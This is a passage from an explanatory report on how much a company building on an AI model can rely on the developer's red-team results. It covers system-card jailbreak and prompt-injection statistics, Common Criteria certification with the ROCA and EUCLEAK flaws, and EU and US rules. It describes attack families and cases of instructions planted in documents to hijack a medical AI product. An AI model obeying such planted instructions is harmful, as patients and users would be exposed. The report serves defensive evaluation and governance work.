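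The result also applies only to the system as the red team found it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports responses to plainly harmful requests in two configurations. The model responded harmlessly to 98.54% of them with the system prompt (standing instructions) used on Anthropic's own website, and to 96.34% through the programming interface with no system prompt. The failure rate was therefore about two and a half times as high in the second configuration, which is closer to what a downstream company starts with. (The system prompt may not explain the whole difference, because the interface tests also included runs with the model's "thinking" mode switched off.)

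### Bounties and retesting

A bounty programme pays outsiders who report working jailbreaks, so it can reach people and methods that a hired team would miss. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls below what a novice might pay. A large reward that goes unclaimed for months is some evidence that jailbreaks are hard to find. But it could also go unclaimed because it is too small, the rules exclude useful methods, or people who find jailbreaks prefer to keep or sell them.

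When a new jailbreak is reported, developers can also test related attacks. Clymer and colleagues suggest making many variations of the jailbreak and giving each to a different red teamer, to see how well patching works. If a patch stops only the original, the developer hasn't fixed the underlying weakness.

Retesting a system after a change helps show whether earlier results still apply. A new filter, system prompt or tool can matter as much as a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and carried out new rounds of automated red teaming. The reruns can show that old fixes still work, but the new red teaming is better evidence about new attacks.

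Anthropic tested Opus 5's safeguards against cyber misuse on an earlier snapshot of the model. It says its safeguards generally work the same across snapshots, and it is confident that the results represent the final version. That may be true, but repeating a random tenth of the attacks on the final version would have checked this directly.

### What two system cards disclose

OpenAI's card for Astra comes close to reporting results by attack family. It reports fixed jailbreak prompts separately from attackers that adapt over several turns, and prompt injections typed by the user separately from those planted in outside material. OpenAI says it ran the jailbreak tests without its production safeguards, so the results measure only the model's own resistance. For the fixed prompts, the card gives the subjects (biology, violence and cybersecurity) and 95% confidence intervals.

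OpenAI also used held-out attackers. Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacking model that had generated no training data, and OpenAI describes the multi-turn attackers as "quite different" from those used in training. But it doesn't name the attackers' methods. Two attacking models can both rely on role-play, so holding out an attacker doesn't necessarily hold out a family of attacks. By contrast, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reported separate rates for four named families. OpenAI also designed the fixed prompts to break earlier models, so those models' lower scores are unsurprising and Astra's improvement is harder to interpret.

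The prompt-injection results show why the source of the attacks matters. In OpenAI's internal test of planted instructions, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell by a factor of about 18. That test used GPT-Red, whose approach OpenAI also used to train Astra. On 1,810 attacks selected by Gray Swan, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, only a threefold reduction. The two tests count successes differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If attempts were independent, the internal rates would imply that the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 44% to 3%, still about a fourteenfold reduction.

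OpenAI's figure of 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol also differs from the 20.0% that Anthropic had published for the same model on a Gray Swan benchmark. The attacks or the model's settings may have differed, so readers can compare the figures only if they know exactly which attacks and settings each test used.

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives more detail about the red team's budget. In the tests of its cyber safeguards, an internal automated attacker could make up to 400 calls to the model. One outside firm spent about 100 hours and completed one task, another spent about 16 hours and completed none, and Gray Swan's automated attacker failed with 150 attempts per task. But that part of the card doesn't break the results down by attack family. Anthropic doesn't expect the one successful method to work readily on other tasks, but it doesn't report testing this.

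### A model statement of scope

A short statement of scope could fill most of these gaps. The example below, for an imaginary product, lists the excluded attacks because a reader might otherwise assume that the red team had tried them.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Version | Model snapshot of 1 September 2026, input filter 2.1 and output classifier 4.0 |
| Configuration | The complete product with its default system prompt and web search. It had no access to email or payments. Account bans were off, and testers learned when they would have triggered one. |
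| Dates | 7 to 25 September 2026 |
| Families | Role-play, encoding, persuasion, and iterative search by an attacking model. The safeguards' developers had trained on the first two and had no access to the search attacks before the test. |
| Budget | Six outside testers spent 40 hours each and had full documentation of the safeguards. The attacking model could send 200 messages for each of 100 forbidden requests. |
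| Counting and judging | A request counts as a success if at least one attempt on it worked. Two people checked every answer that the automated judge flagged and 500 randomly chosen answers that it didn't. |
| Results | Role-play succeeded on 1 of 100 requests, encoding on 0, persuasion on 4 and iterative search on 9. |
| Exclusions | Languages other than English, images, audio, planted instructions, attackers with several accounts, and any family not listed above |
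| Permitted inference | The rates describe similar attacks within this budget on this version and configuration. They do not estimate the success rate of any excluded attack. |
| Retesting | The developer will repeat the test after any change to the model, filter, classifier, system prompt or tools. |

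## What does a product security certificate allow a buyer to assume?

Few buyers can test a chip or a firewall themselves, so buyers of security products relied on written statements of scope long before AI developers published system cards. Under the best-known scheme, the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), independent laboratories evaluate products and national bodies certify them. Most evaluations cost hundreds of thousands of euros, but the resulting certificate supports a much narrower claim than "this product is secure".

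### From security target to certificate

An evaluation has five main steps:

1. The vendor writes a *security target*. It lists the threats the product should resist, the functions that counter them, and assumptions about where and how customers will use the product. Vendors usually start from a template for their type of product, called a protection profile.
2. The vendor fixes the version and settings that the laboratory will evaluate. A feature outside this boundary gets no assurance, even if it comes in the same box.
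3. The vendor chooses an Evaluation Assurance Level from EAL1 to EAL7, which determines how much evidence the laboratory has to examine.
4. The laboratory checks the design and the development process, tests the product and tries to break it.
5. The national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, normally valid for five years.

A higher assurance level means that evaluators examined the security target's claims more closely, not that the claims are broader. The assumptions behind those claims can exclude threats that matter a great deal to the buyer. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of a version of Windows that was certified at EAL4 for a well-managed community of non-hostile users. A company that lets strangers log in can't rely on that certificate, however thorough the evaluation was. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and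 colleagues, 2024) mentions a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed a secure network interface, although many buyers would worry most about an attacker on the network.

The standard also has five levels of vulnerability analysis, which is the laboratory's own search for weaknesses. At the lowest level, evaluators look up publicly known weaknesses and test the product for them. At higher levels, they also study the design, search more methodically, and require the product to withstand attackers with greater "attack potential". They measure this by giving each attack points for the time, expertise, design knowledge, equipment and access to the product it requires. The product passes if every attack they find requires more attack potential than the chosen level covers.

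A vulnerability-analysis level therefore describes the attacker's resources in more detail than most red-team reports on AI models do. But evaluators can score only the attacks they think of, so a high level does not guarantee that they covered every attack family.

The certificate also applies to a specific version of the product. A vendor can add small changes through a "maintenance update", while larger ones require another evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates to products in which a vulnerability was found after certification. One vendor had revised the manual to have customers leave a vulnerable feature switched off. Another took three years to fix three vulnerabilities that were already public when the product received its certificate. Several vendors argued that the vulnerability lay outside the part of the product that was evaluated, and gave their reasons in reports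 that the public can't read. In all these cases the certificate could remain valid while the buyer's risk depended on details in the documents behind it.

### Building on a certified component

A bank card may combine one company's chip, another's operating system and a third's payment application. Re-evaluating every part for each new card would be slow and expensive, so the Common Criteria allow *composite evaluation*. One laboratory evaluates the chip. When a company wants a certificate for the chip combined with its software, a second laboratory reuses the chip's results and checks that the software follows the instructions supplied with the chip. For example, the instructions might tell programmers to run a sensitive calculation twice and compare the answers, in case an attacker has disturbed the chip. The second laboratory would check that the software does this, but wouldn't repeat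 all the attacks on the chip.

In composite evaluation, a new product can reuse a component's test results only if it respects the component's conditions of use and the results are still recent enough to trust. A company that builds on an AI model someone else tested is in a similar position, except that it often has no second laboratory to test the finished product.

The second condition matters because attack methods improve while a chip stays the same. The German and Dutch certification bodies require a new evaluation of the oldest certificate in a composite chain every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues checked smart cards from three national schemes against that limit. Only 1% of the Dutch products relied on an older certificate, compared with 19% of the French and 23% of the German ones. Some reassessments may be unpublished, however, and the figure for recent French products was only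 4%. They also found 14 products with a component whose certificate had already been archived when the product's own certificate was issued. A buyer who checks only the date on the finished product's certificate would not learn that a component's certificate was old or archived.

### ROCA: a flaw that outsiders found in the keys

In 2017, researchers published a flaw in a software library that Infineon, one of the largest makers of security chips, supplied for generating RSA keys. An RSA public key is the product of two large secret prime numbers. Anyone who can recover the primes can forge the owner's signatures and read messages encrypted to the owner. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that the library built every prime from the same formula,

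p = k × M + (65537^a mod M),

where M is a known number, the product of many small primes, and only k and a are secret. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, but k and a together have only 99 bits. The library was therefore choosing from about 2^99 possible primes instead of something near 2^256. That is still too many to try one at a time, so the researchers adapted a known method for recovering a prime from partial information about it. They estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost at most $76 in rented computing, and a 2,048-bit key, the most common length at the time, about $40,000.

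The attack, called ROCA, needs only the public key, so the attacker never has to touch the card. The flawed code was in use by 2012 at the latest. The researchers told Infineon in February 2017 and the public that October, so the flaw was not publicly known for about five years or more. They estimated that it affected at least tens of millions of devices, some of them certified at EAL5 or above. In a random sample of 130,152 Estonian citizens, 55% had identity cards with vulnerable keys.

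Infineon had designed the library with protections against attacks that measure a chip's physical behaviour or disturb its calculations. Those protections didn't help against ROCA, which uses arithmetic on a number that the card's owner makes public. Resistance to physical attacks did not carry over to this mathematical one, and gave no reason to expect that it would. Ordinary functional tests wouldn't have revealed the flaw either, because the keys encrypted and signed correctly.

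Nemec and colleagues partly blame secrecy. Infineon supplied the library only as compiled code, even for certification. The researchers inferred the formula without seeing any code, from statistical patterns in a large number of keys. They also criticise the scoring of attacks, because a product earns extra points when its design is hard for attackers to obtain. Those points reflect a real obstacle, since an attacker who has to reconstruct a design needs more time. But secrecy also delays researchers who would report a flaw, and the manufacturer keeps selling the product in the meantime.

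### EUCLEAK: a flaw within a familiar family

The second Infineon case is harder to explain by a gap between families of attack, because smart-card evaluators have tested for side-channel attacks for many years. In these attacks, the attacker works out a secret from physical traces of a calculation, such as its timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published a side-channel attack called EUCLEAK. He found that the time taken by one step in Infineon's digital-signature software depended on a secret number. With a few minutes' physical access to the chip, an attacker could record enough electromagnetic measurements to extract the private key. Roche demonstrated this on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to online accounts.

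Roche says the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level of vulnerability analysis. The number of affected certified products may differ. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) apparently had the flaw and had to be recertified, because only updated software met the security requirements.

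The 80 evaluations that missed the flaw may amount to far fewer independent tests. If each had had an independent 5% chance of finding it, all 80 would have missed it less than 2% of the time. So either the chance was much lower than 5% or the evaluations were far from independent. The second explanation is plausible because, in composite evaluation, laboratories reuse one another's results, and those that run new tests may use similar methods. Likewise, when several companies cite one developer's red-team report for their own products, their claims may all depend on a single test.

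### How far a weak component spreads

To find out how many products depend on one another, Janovsky and colleagues collected the public documents of 5,394 certified products and recorded every reference to another product's certificate. They classified 400 of the 2,712 references by hand, then trained a program to tell whether a reference was to a reused component or to an earlier version of the same product. The program was right in roughly 90% of cases.

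Reuse was concentrated in smart cards, about 62% of which reused a component from another certified product, compared with 3% of products unrelated to smart cards. In November 2023, 23% of smart cards with a valid certificate depended on at least one of the ten most widely reused products, all of which were chips. The most widely reused was an Infineon chip with the library vulnerable to the ROCA attack, and 77 other certified products depended on it directly or through another component.

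A product that references a flawed one doesn't necessarily inherit the flaw, because it may not use the flawed function. Nemec and colleagues examined 13 bank payment cards. Six had Infineon chips, but none of those six had produced its keys with the flawed method. To estimate how often flaws would spread, Janovsky and colleagues took the most widely reused product in each of a number of clusters and checked by hand the 245 references leading to those products. In 69% of the references, the referring product used the whole of the reused one, so a serious flaw would probably have spread. The largest cluster, with 707 products, was too big to check by hand. They left it out, so the estimate may be wrong for the part of the market where reuse is most extensive.

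Nobody seems to have an exact count of the certified products that ROCA affected. In 2023, Janovsky and colleagues matched the flaw to 16 certified smart cards through the US National Vulnerability Database, but smart-card makers rarely report vulnerabilities there, so that figure is probably much too low. They also traced the chips inside two products named in an official warning and found more than a hundred certificates that referred to those chips, but these may cover some products that never generated a weak key.

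Estonia's identity card was not among the hundred because it used a different certified chip with the same library, and the search followed references to the named chips. EU governments had received the warning on 20 June 2017, but it named a company that had built products on the chip instead of the chip's manufacturer, and Estonia's government didn't learn that its cards were affected until early September. A company that uses an AI safeguard could miss a warning in the same way. If researchers break a filter built on a certain open model, the company needs to know whether its own filter uses that model, and it can't learn that from a list of vendors.

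### Assumptions that travel with a part

Car manufacturers have a related problem with electronic parts. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a part before knowing which vehicle will use it. Such a part is called a "safety element out of context".

The supplier can't analyse the hazards of an unknown vehicle, so it writes down assumptions about that vehicle. These cover what the part will have to do, under what conditions, and what the surrounding system will do if the part fails. The supplier then designs and tests the part against the assumptions, and passes them to the carmaker with the part. The carmaker has to check each assumption against the actual vehicle. If one is false, the carmaker must change the vehicle's design, have the part changed, or show that the difference doesn't affect safety.

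Suppose a supplier designs a steering controller on the assumption that a separate circuit will restart it within 10 milliseconds if it freezes. If a carmaker installs it with a circuit that takes 100 milliseconds, the wheel could be without control for ten times as long as the supplier allowed. The supplier's tests no longer show that the car is safe, even if they were excellent.

Under both the Common Criteria and ISO 26262, a company that buys a product can rely on its assurance only if the assumptions behind it hold, and the company has to make sure they do. Checking these assumptions matters more for security than for most mechanical and electrical faults, because an attacker can look for one that the company forgot to check. A false assumption about how a steering controller fails, by contrast, does harm only if the controller happens to freeze.

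For an AI model, the assumptions would cover the same details as a red team's statement of scope, such as the system prompt, filters and tools. If the developer red-teamed a chatbot without email access, a company that adds email breaks one of these assumptions. The reported success rates are then no evidence that the new product resists planted instructions to send someone a private document. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 suggest that even removing a system prompt can matter.

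Few buyers of AI models receive a list of such assumptions. A useful list would be specific enough for the buyer to check against its own product, with entries like "the input filter, version 2.1, checks every message and every retrieved document" rather than "deploy with appropriate safeguards". The EU AI Act sets a comparable limit on cybersecurity certificates, which count towards compliance only as far as they cover the Act's requirements.

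### The case for certification

ROCA and EUCLEAK show that certified products can contain serious flaws for years. Certification could still be useful if it makes products harder to attack than they would be without the scheme.

The best statistical evidence on this is mixed. Janovsky and colleagues compared the assurance levels of certified products, excluding smart cards, with the vulnerabilities that became public while their certificates were valid. Assurance level had a correlation of −0.28 with the severity of vulnerabilities and −0.02 with their number, the latter indistinguishable from zero. The level of vulnerability analysis had correlations of −0.34 with severity and −0.08 with number. These correlations don't prove that the evaluations made the products safer, because vendors may choose high levels for simpler products or for products they already built with more care. The comparison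 also included only certified products, so it can't show how uncertified ones would have done.

EUCLEAK offers some support for the view that certified chips raise an attacker's costs. Even with the flaw, an attacker had to get hold of the device, measure it with specialised equipment and know how to interpret the signals. That is a much smaller threat than remote password theft. ROCA is a poor example, since a remote attacker could break a 1,024-bit key for less than $100.

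Certification also makes it easier to establish who is responsible for a flaw. The vendor has put its claims in writing in the security target, and the laboratory and the national body have put their names to the evaluation. When researchers find a flaw, everyone can check whether the vendor made a false claim, the evaluators missed an attack they should have tried, or the customer ignored an assumption. Without a security target, people often can't agree on what went wrong. Whether any of them has to pay for the harm is a separate legal question.

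Third, certification helps with recalls. Certificates identify exact versions, and their references help investigators find other products with the same component. National bodies can also withdraw a certificate or require a new evaluation, as the BSI apparently did after EUCLEAK. These records don't guarantee a quick response. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reports that Estonia blocked the affected identity cards on 3 November, about two months after the government learned of the problem, and issued new digital credentials for them. Better records of which products contained the library might have led to an earlier warning.

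A flawed AI model can be easier to recall than a flawed smart card. Infineon's library was often stored in memory that nobody could rewrite, so the only complete fix was to replace the card. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, and it knows whom to notify. Customers need to know even about improvements, because any change may invalidate tests they ran on the old version. Open-weight models are more like the smart cards, because anyone can copy one into a product and the developer has no complete list of companies to warn.

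## What do AI rules require of a company that builds on a model someone else tested?

EU law holds a company responsible for how well certain AI products withstand attacks, even when another company developed and tested the underlying model. It doesn't give the company responsible for the product a right to the developer's red-team results. American state laws on advanced AI place almost no duties on such a company, because they regulate the largest developers.

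The main European law is the AI Act, in force since August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026, postponing several duties and changing suppliers' obligations to their customers. The Act distinguishes AI models, such as large language models, from AI systems, the products that companies build on them. The *provider* of a model or system is the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation, such as a hospital, that uses a system in its work.

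### Who receives the red-team results

The Act requires red-teaming only from providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models so capable that harm from them could spread widely through the products built on them. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls in this group. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires these providers to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the fines for general-purpose model providers since 2 August 2026.

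Article 55 doesn't specify which types of attack to test or what resources the attacker should have. Its focus on systemic risk also limits what a buyer can expect from the tests. A developer might reasonably spend most of its red-team hours on jailbreaks that could help someone build a biological weapon, and very few on planted instructions that could corrupt a patient's record.

Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows a European harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. A developer can also follow an approved code of practice or show the Commission that it uses other adequate means to comply. A recital in the 2026 amendments notes that the codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of compliance. In each case, the developer shows only that it met its own duties, and Article 55 doesn't let a company that builds on the model count this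 as evidence about the company's product.

The developer must keep a technical file that the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models) and national authorities can request. Annex XI lists what the file must contain. For models with systemic risk, according to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the file must describe in detail the evaluations, including their results, criteria and metrics, and, where applicable, the internal or external red teaming. The authorities must treat what they receive as confidential.

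Companies that build on the model get a different document under Article 53. The European Commission's *Annex XII* gives its minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is intended for, the systems it can go into and the acceptable use policies;
- its release date, distribution, licence, architecture and number of parameters;
- the form and maximum size of its inputs and outputs;
- how it interacts with other hardware and software, and what a company needs in order to integrate it;
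- information on the data used for training, testing and validation, where applicable.

The list in Annex XII includes neither evaluation results nor red teaming. Its last item covers the data used in tests, but not the model's results. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code of practice's transparency chapter covers only Annex XII and the first section of Annex XI, so it also leaves out the red-team documentation, which is in the second section.

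Annex XII doesn't require developers to give red-team results to downstream companies, but it is only a minimum. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) points out that the information must also give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable them to meet their own obligations. If planted instructions succeed against a model 20% of the time, that is surely a limitation. But the legislators put evaluation results in the authorities' file and left them out of the downstream one, which suggests that they meant the results to stay with the authorities. A reasonable reading is that a developer has to disclose a serious weakness it knows about, but can describe it in general terms, without giving the attacks, the success rates or the judge.

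Even on the more generous reading, a developer that never tried an attack family has no result to disclose, and Annex XII doesn't require it to list the attacks it didn't test. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the disclosure duty unless their models carry systemic risk.

### When the downstream company becomes the provider

The Act's strictest rules for products apply to "high-risk" systems. One kind is a system that is, or is part of, a product that needs an outside assessment under EU safety law, such as many medical devices (Annex I). Another is a system for a use listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage. A company that builds a high-risk system on a model it bought and sells the system under its own name is the system's provider from the start.

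A company can also become the provider of a system that someone else developed. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways:

1. It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The third could happen to a firm that takes a general-purpose chatbot and sells it for triage. The firm then has all the duties of a provider, and the chatbot's original provider is no longer responsible under the Act for the triage system.

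The original provider still has to help the new one. Since the 2026 amendments, this expressly includes providing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing "known limitations and failure modes", and giving targeted access for testing, where relevant. This is much closer to what the company needs than Annex XII. However, the original provider does not have to provide any of this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk system.

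Article 25(4) separately covers the more common case, in which a company builds its own high-risk system on a bought model. The company and its supplier must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that rule out high-risk uses can't opt out of this requirement, although they can still refuse to sell. The 2026 amendments also made breaches of these two supplier duties punishable by fines. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

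The Act leaves the contents of the agreement to the parties. A company could ask for a full statement of the red team's scope, including what it excluded. It would have a good argument that it needs this to comply, but a small firm may struggle to get special terms from a large developer. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms.

Two other situations make Article 25(4) hard to apply. The article exempts free and open-source tools but not general-purpose models, so the developer of an open-weight model seems to need agreements with companies it has never heard of. The Act doesn't explain how that would work. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. If a company gets its model through a cloud service, for example, the supplier that signs the agreement may never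 have seen the red-team results.

Article 25 doesn't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until then, downstream companies depend on Article 53, their contracts and whatever the developer publishes.

### What the finished product has to withstand

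Article 15, which starts on the same dates, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's *Article 15* lists attacks including data and model poisoning (tampering with training data or the model itself), adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality. The list omits prompt injection but is not exhaustive. The article also requires systems to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter a system's use or output, which describes prompt injection well.

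This duty applies to the assembled system, so a good test result for the model alone can't satisfy it. But the article doesn't define "appropriate" by any success rate or set of attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both this article and Article 55. Unless a harmonised standard specifies what to test, each company will have to choose its own attacks and justify the choice.

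Under Article 13, the company must also state in a high-risk system's instructions the levels of robustness and cybersecurity to which it tested the system, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower them. A hospital using the system is therefore entitled to more information about the system's tests than the company was entitled to about the model's tests.

Another provision addresses untested attacks much more directly. From 2 December 2026, the amended Act bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban can cover a system intended for other purposes if its design makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and it lacks adequate safeguards. According to a recital, adequate safeguards must take account of "reasonably foreseeable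 circumvention", and the provider must respond to reports that users have got round them.

A company that builds an image app on another developer's model can't rely only on having stopped the attacks it tried. Its safeguards may still be inadequate if it should have foreseen another method. The rules treat a method that nobody could have foreseen differently, at least until someone reports it. This division of responsibility seems fair, but courts will have to decide what is foreseeable when researchers constantly publish new jailbreaks.

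Under Article 42, a high-risk system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme (one of which builds on the Common Criteria) is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the certificate covers them. The 2026 amendments added a similar rule for products that comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software. A recital limits this rule to requirements covered by the manufacturer's declaration of conformity, so a declaration about encryption and updates would be no evidence that a system resists planted instructions. Neither rule covers accuracy or robustness. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* dates the new rule to 2 August 2026, so companies can already use it, although the duty it helps them meet doesn't begin until late 2027 at the earliest.

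The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to exercise due diligence when it integrates third-party components, including open-source ones, so that they don't compromise the product's security. A recital suggests checking whether the component complies with the Act, gets regular security updates and appears in vulnerability databases, or running additional security tests. The first three checks suit ordinary software better than language models, because a model's susceptibility to persuasion will seldom appear in such a database. A careful manufacturer would therefore need to run its own tests. The duty applies from 11 December 2027, and is clearer for a model that ships inside the product than for one the product reaches over the internet.

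### What American auditors and verifiers check

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to frontier model developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Wilson Sonsini reports that a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that the audit rules take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the law. A typical downstream company is far below both thresholds.

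The developer writes and publishes a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, the measures against them, cybersecurity and outside evaluations. An auditor then checks the developer against that framework. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the bill became law, lists three questions for the audit: whether the developer follows its framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps.

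The range of attacks an audit covers therefore depends largely on what the developer promised to test. If the developer's framework includes a promise to run jailbreak tests for biological weapons, the auditor can confirm that the developer ran them, but has no clear duty to ask why it never tested prompt injection. An ambitious framework also gives the auditor more to fault, which could discourage developers from promising much. The audit is still useful because the auditor must get access to all necessary materials, as DLA Piper (2026) notes, and can find out whether a published claim is true. Outside critics can then argue about whether the developer promised enough.

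Companies that build on a model can read its audit results, but they can't enforce the law themselves. According to Carahsoft, a technology supplier, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Only the state's Attorney General can seek fines, which go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the law creates no private right to sue. A company that relied on a misleading audit summary would need another legal basis for a claim.

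California chose a voluntary approach when Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office, but the agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria.

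GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which doesn't specify any attacks. Applicants to become verifiers propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency judges whether the applicants are competent. Verifiers may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. Each year they must report on their methods, funding and governance. They don't have to report results for particular models, so a buyer may not learn what a verifier found.

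Verification under SB 813 is voluntary and has little legal effect. It doesn't amount to state endorsement of a model. Under an earlier version of the bill, verifiers would have certified models, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the enacted law contains no such certificates. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This applies to companies that modify or use AI as well as those that develop it, so a downstream company could present an audit in its defence, but the court would still have to decide how much the audit proved.

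New York's RAISE Act and California's earlier law on frontier models, SB 53, broadly require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that neither law requires outside audits. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

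These disclosures may still help a downstream company. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the Illinois law requires developers to publish each model's intended uses and general restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Developers can put all this in a system card. But a model that presents no catastrophic risk may still be easy to manipulate in an ordinary product.

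No federal law fills the gap. A draft bill in Congress would require large developers to hire federally licensed verifiers, according to DLA Piper. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, according to MercoPress's *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

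### A hospital software firm

Suppose a small firm sells software that reads referral letters and test reports, summarises them for doctors and suggests which patients to see first. The software runs on a commercial language model. The model developer's system card reports a low success rate for jailbreaks and doesn't mention prompt injection.

The missing test matters more for this product. Doctors have little reason to jailbreak their own software, but anyone who can get a document into the hospital's files can plant instructions in that document. A successful attack might move a patient down the queue or reveal another patient's records.

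The checks the firm must make depend first on whether its software is a medical device. Software that suggests which patients to see first probably is, and such software usually needs an outside assessment, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act. If the firm removed that function and sold the product only for drafting appointment letters, the product would probably be neither a medical device nor high-risk. The 2026 amendments confirm that AI used solely for convenience or efficiency is not a "safety component", unless its failure would endanger health.

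| Regime | Does it bind the firm? | What must the firm check? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, medical device | Yes, from 2 August 2028 | Whether the finished product has appropriate resistance to attacks, including planted instructions, and what it needs from the developer under their written agreement |
| EU AI Act, letter-drafting version | Not under the high-risk rules | Nothing specific about prompt injection, though it can read the developer's Annex XII information |
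| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes, already, if the software is a medical device | Information security, as part of developing and validating the software to the state of the art |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Only if the software is not a medical device, from 11 December 2027 | Whether the model, as a third-party component, compromises the product's security |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Nothing, though it can read the summary of the developer's audit |
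| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No duty to have an audit | Nothing, though it can hire a verifier and cite the audit in a lawsuit |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Nothing, though it can read what the developer discloses |
| White House accord | No | Nothing |

(Other American rules, such as those on medical devices and health records, may also apply to the firm.)

The firm might avoid the AI Act's high-risk rules for longer than the table suggests. The rules don't apply to a system already on the market on 2 August 2028 unless its design changes significantly after that date. Replacing the language model could well count as a significant change, and developers replace their models often. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to specify where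 existing product law gives equal protection and can replace some of the Act's requirements, possibly including Articles 15 and 25.

The firm should not wait until 2028, because medical device law already requires it to deal with security risks, and it knows of one that nobody has tested. It should plant instructions in sample referral letters and reports, run them through the complete product, and let the attackers adapt their attacks. It should also ask the developer in writing whether anyone has tested the model for prompt injection. Even if the developer reports a good result, the firm still has to test its own product, because the developer has never seen the hospital's documents or the permissions the firm gave the model.

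## Who is liable when a company relied on the developer's tests?

Suppose the hospital software firm skips its own tests because the developer's results look good, and planted instructions then harm a patient. A court may have to decide whether the firm was entitled to rely on those results. American courts have had a starting point for this question since the 1916 case of Donald MacPherson, who was thrown from his Buick when a wooden wheel collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable manufacturer and had not inspected it, although there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the bad wood.

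In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), Cardozo held that Buick was "responsible for the finished product" and could not sell it without "subjecting the component parts to ordinary and simple tests". The ruling let MacPherson sue Buick directly, although he had bought the car from a dealer.

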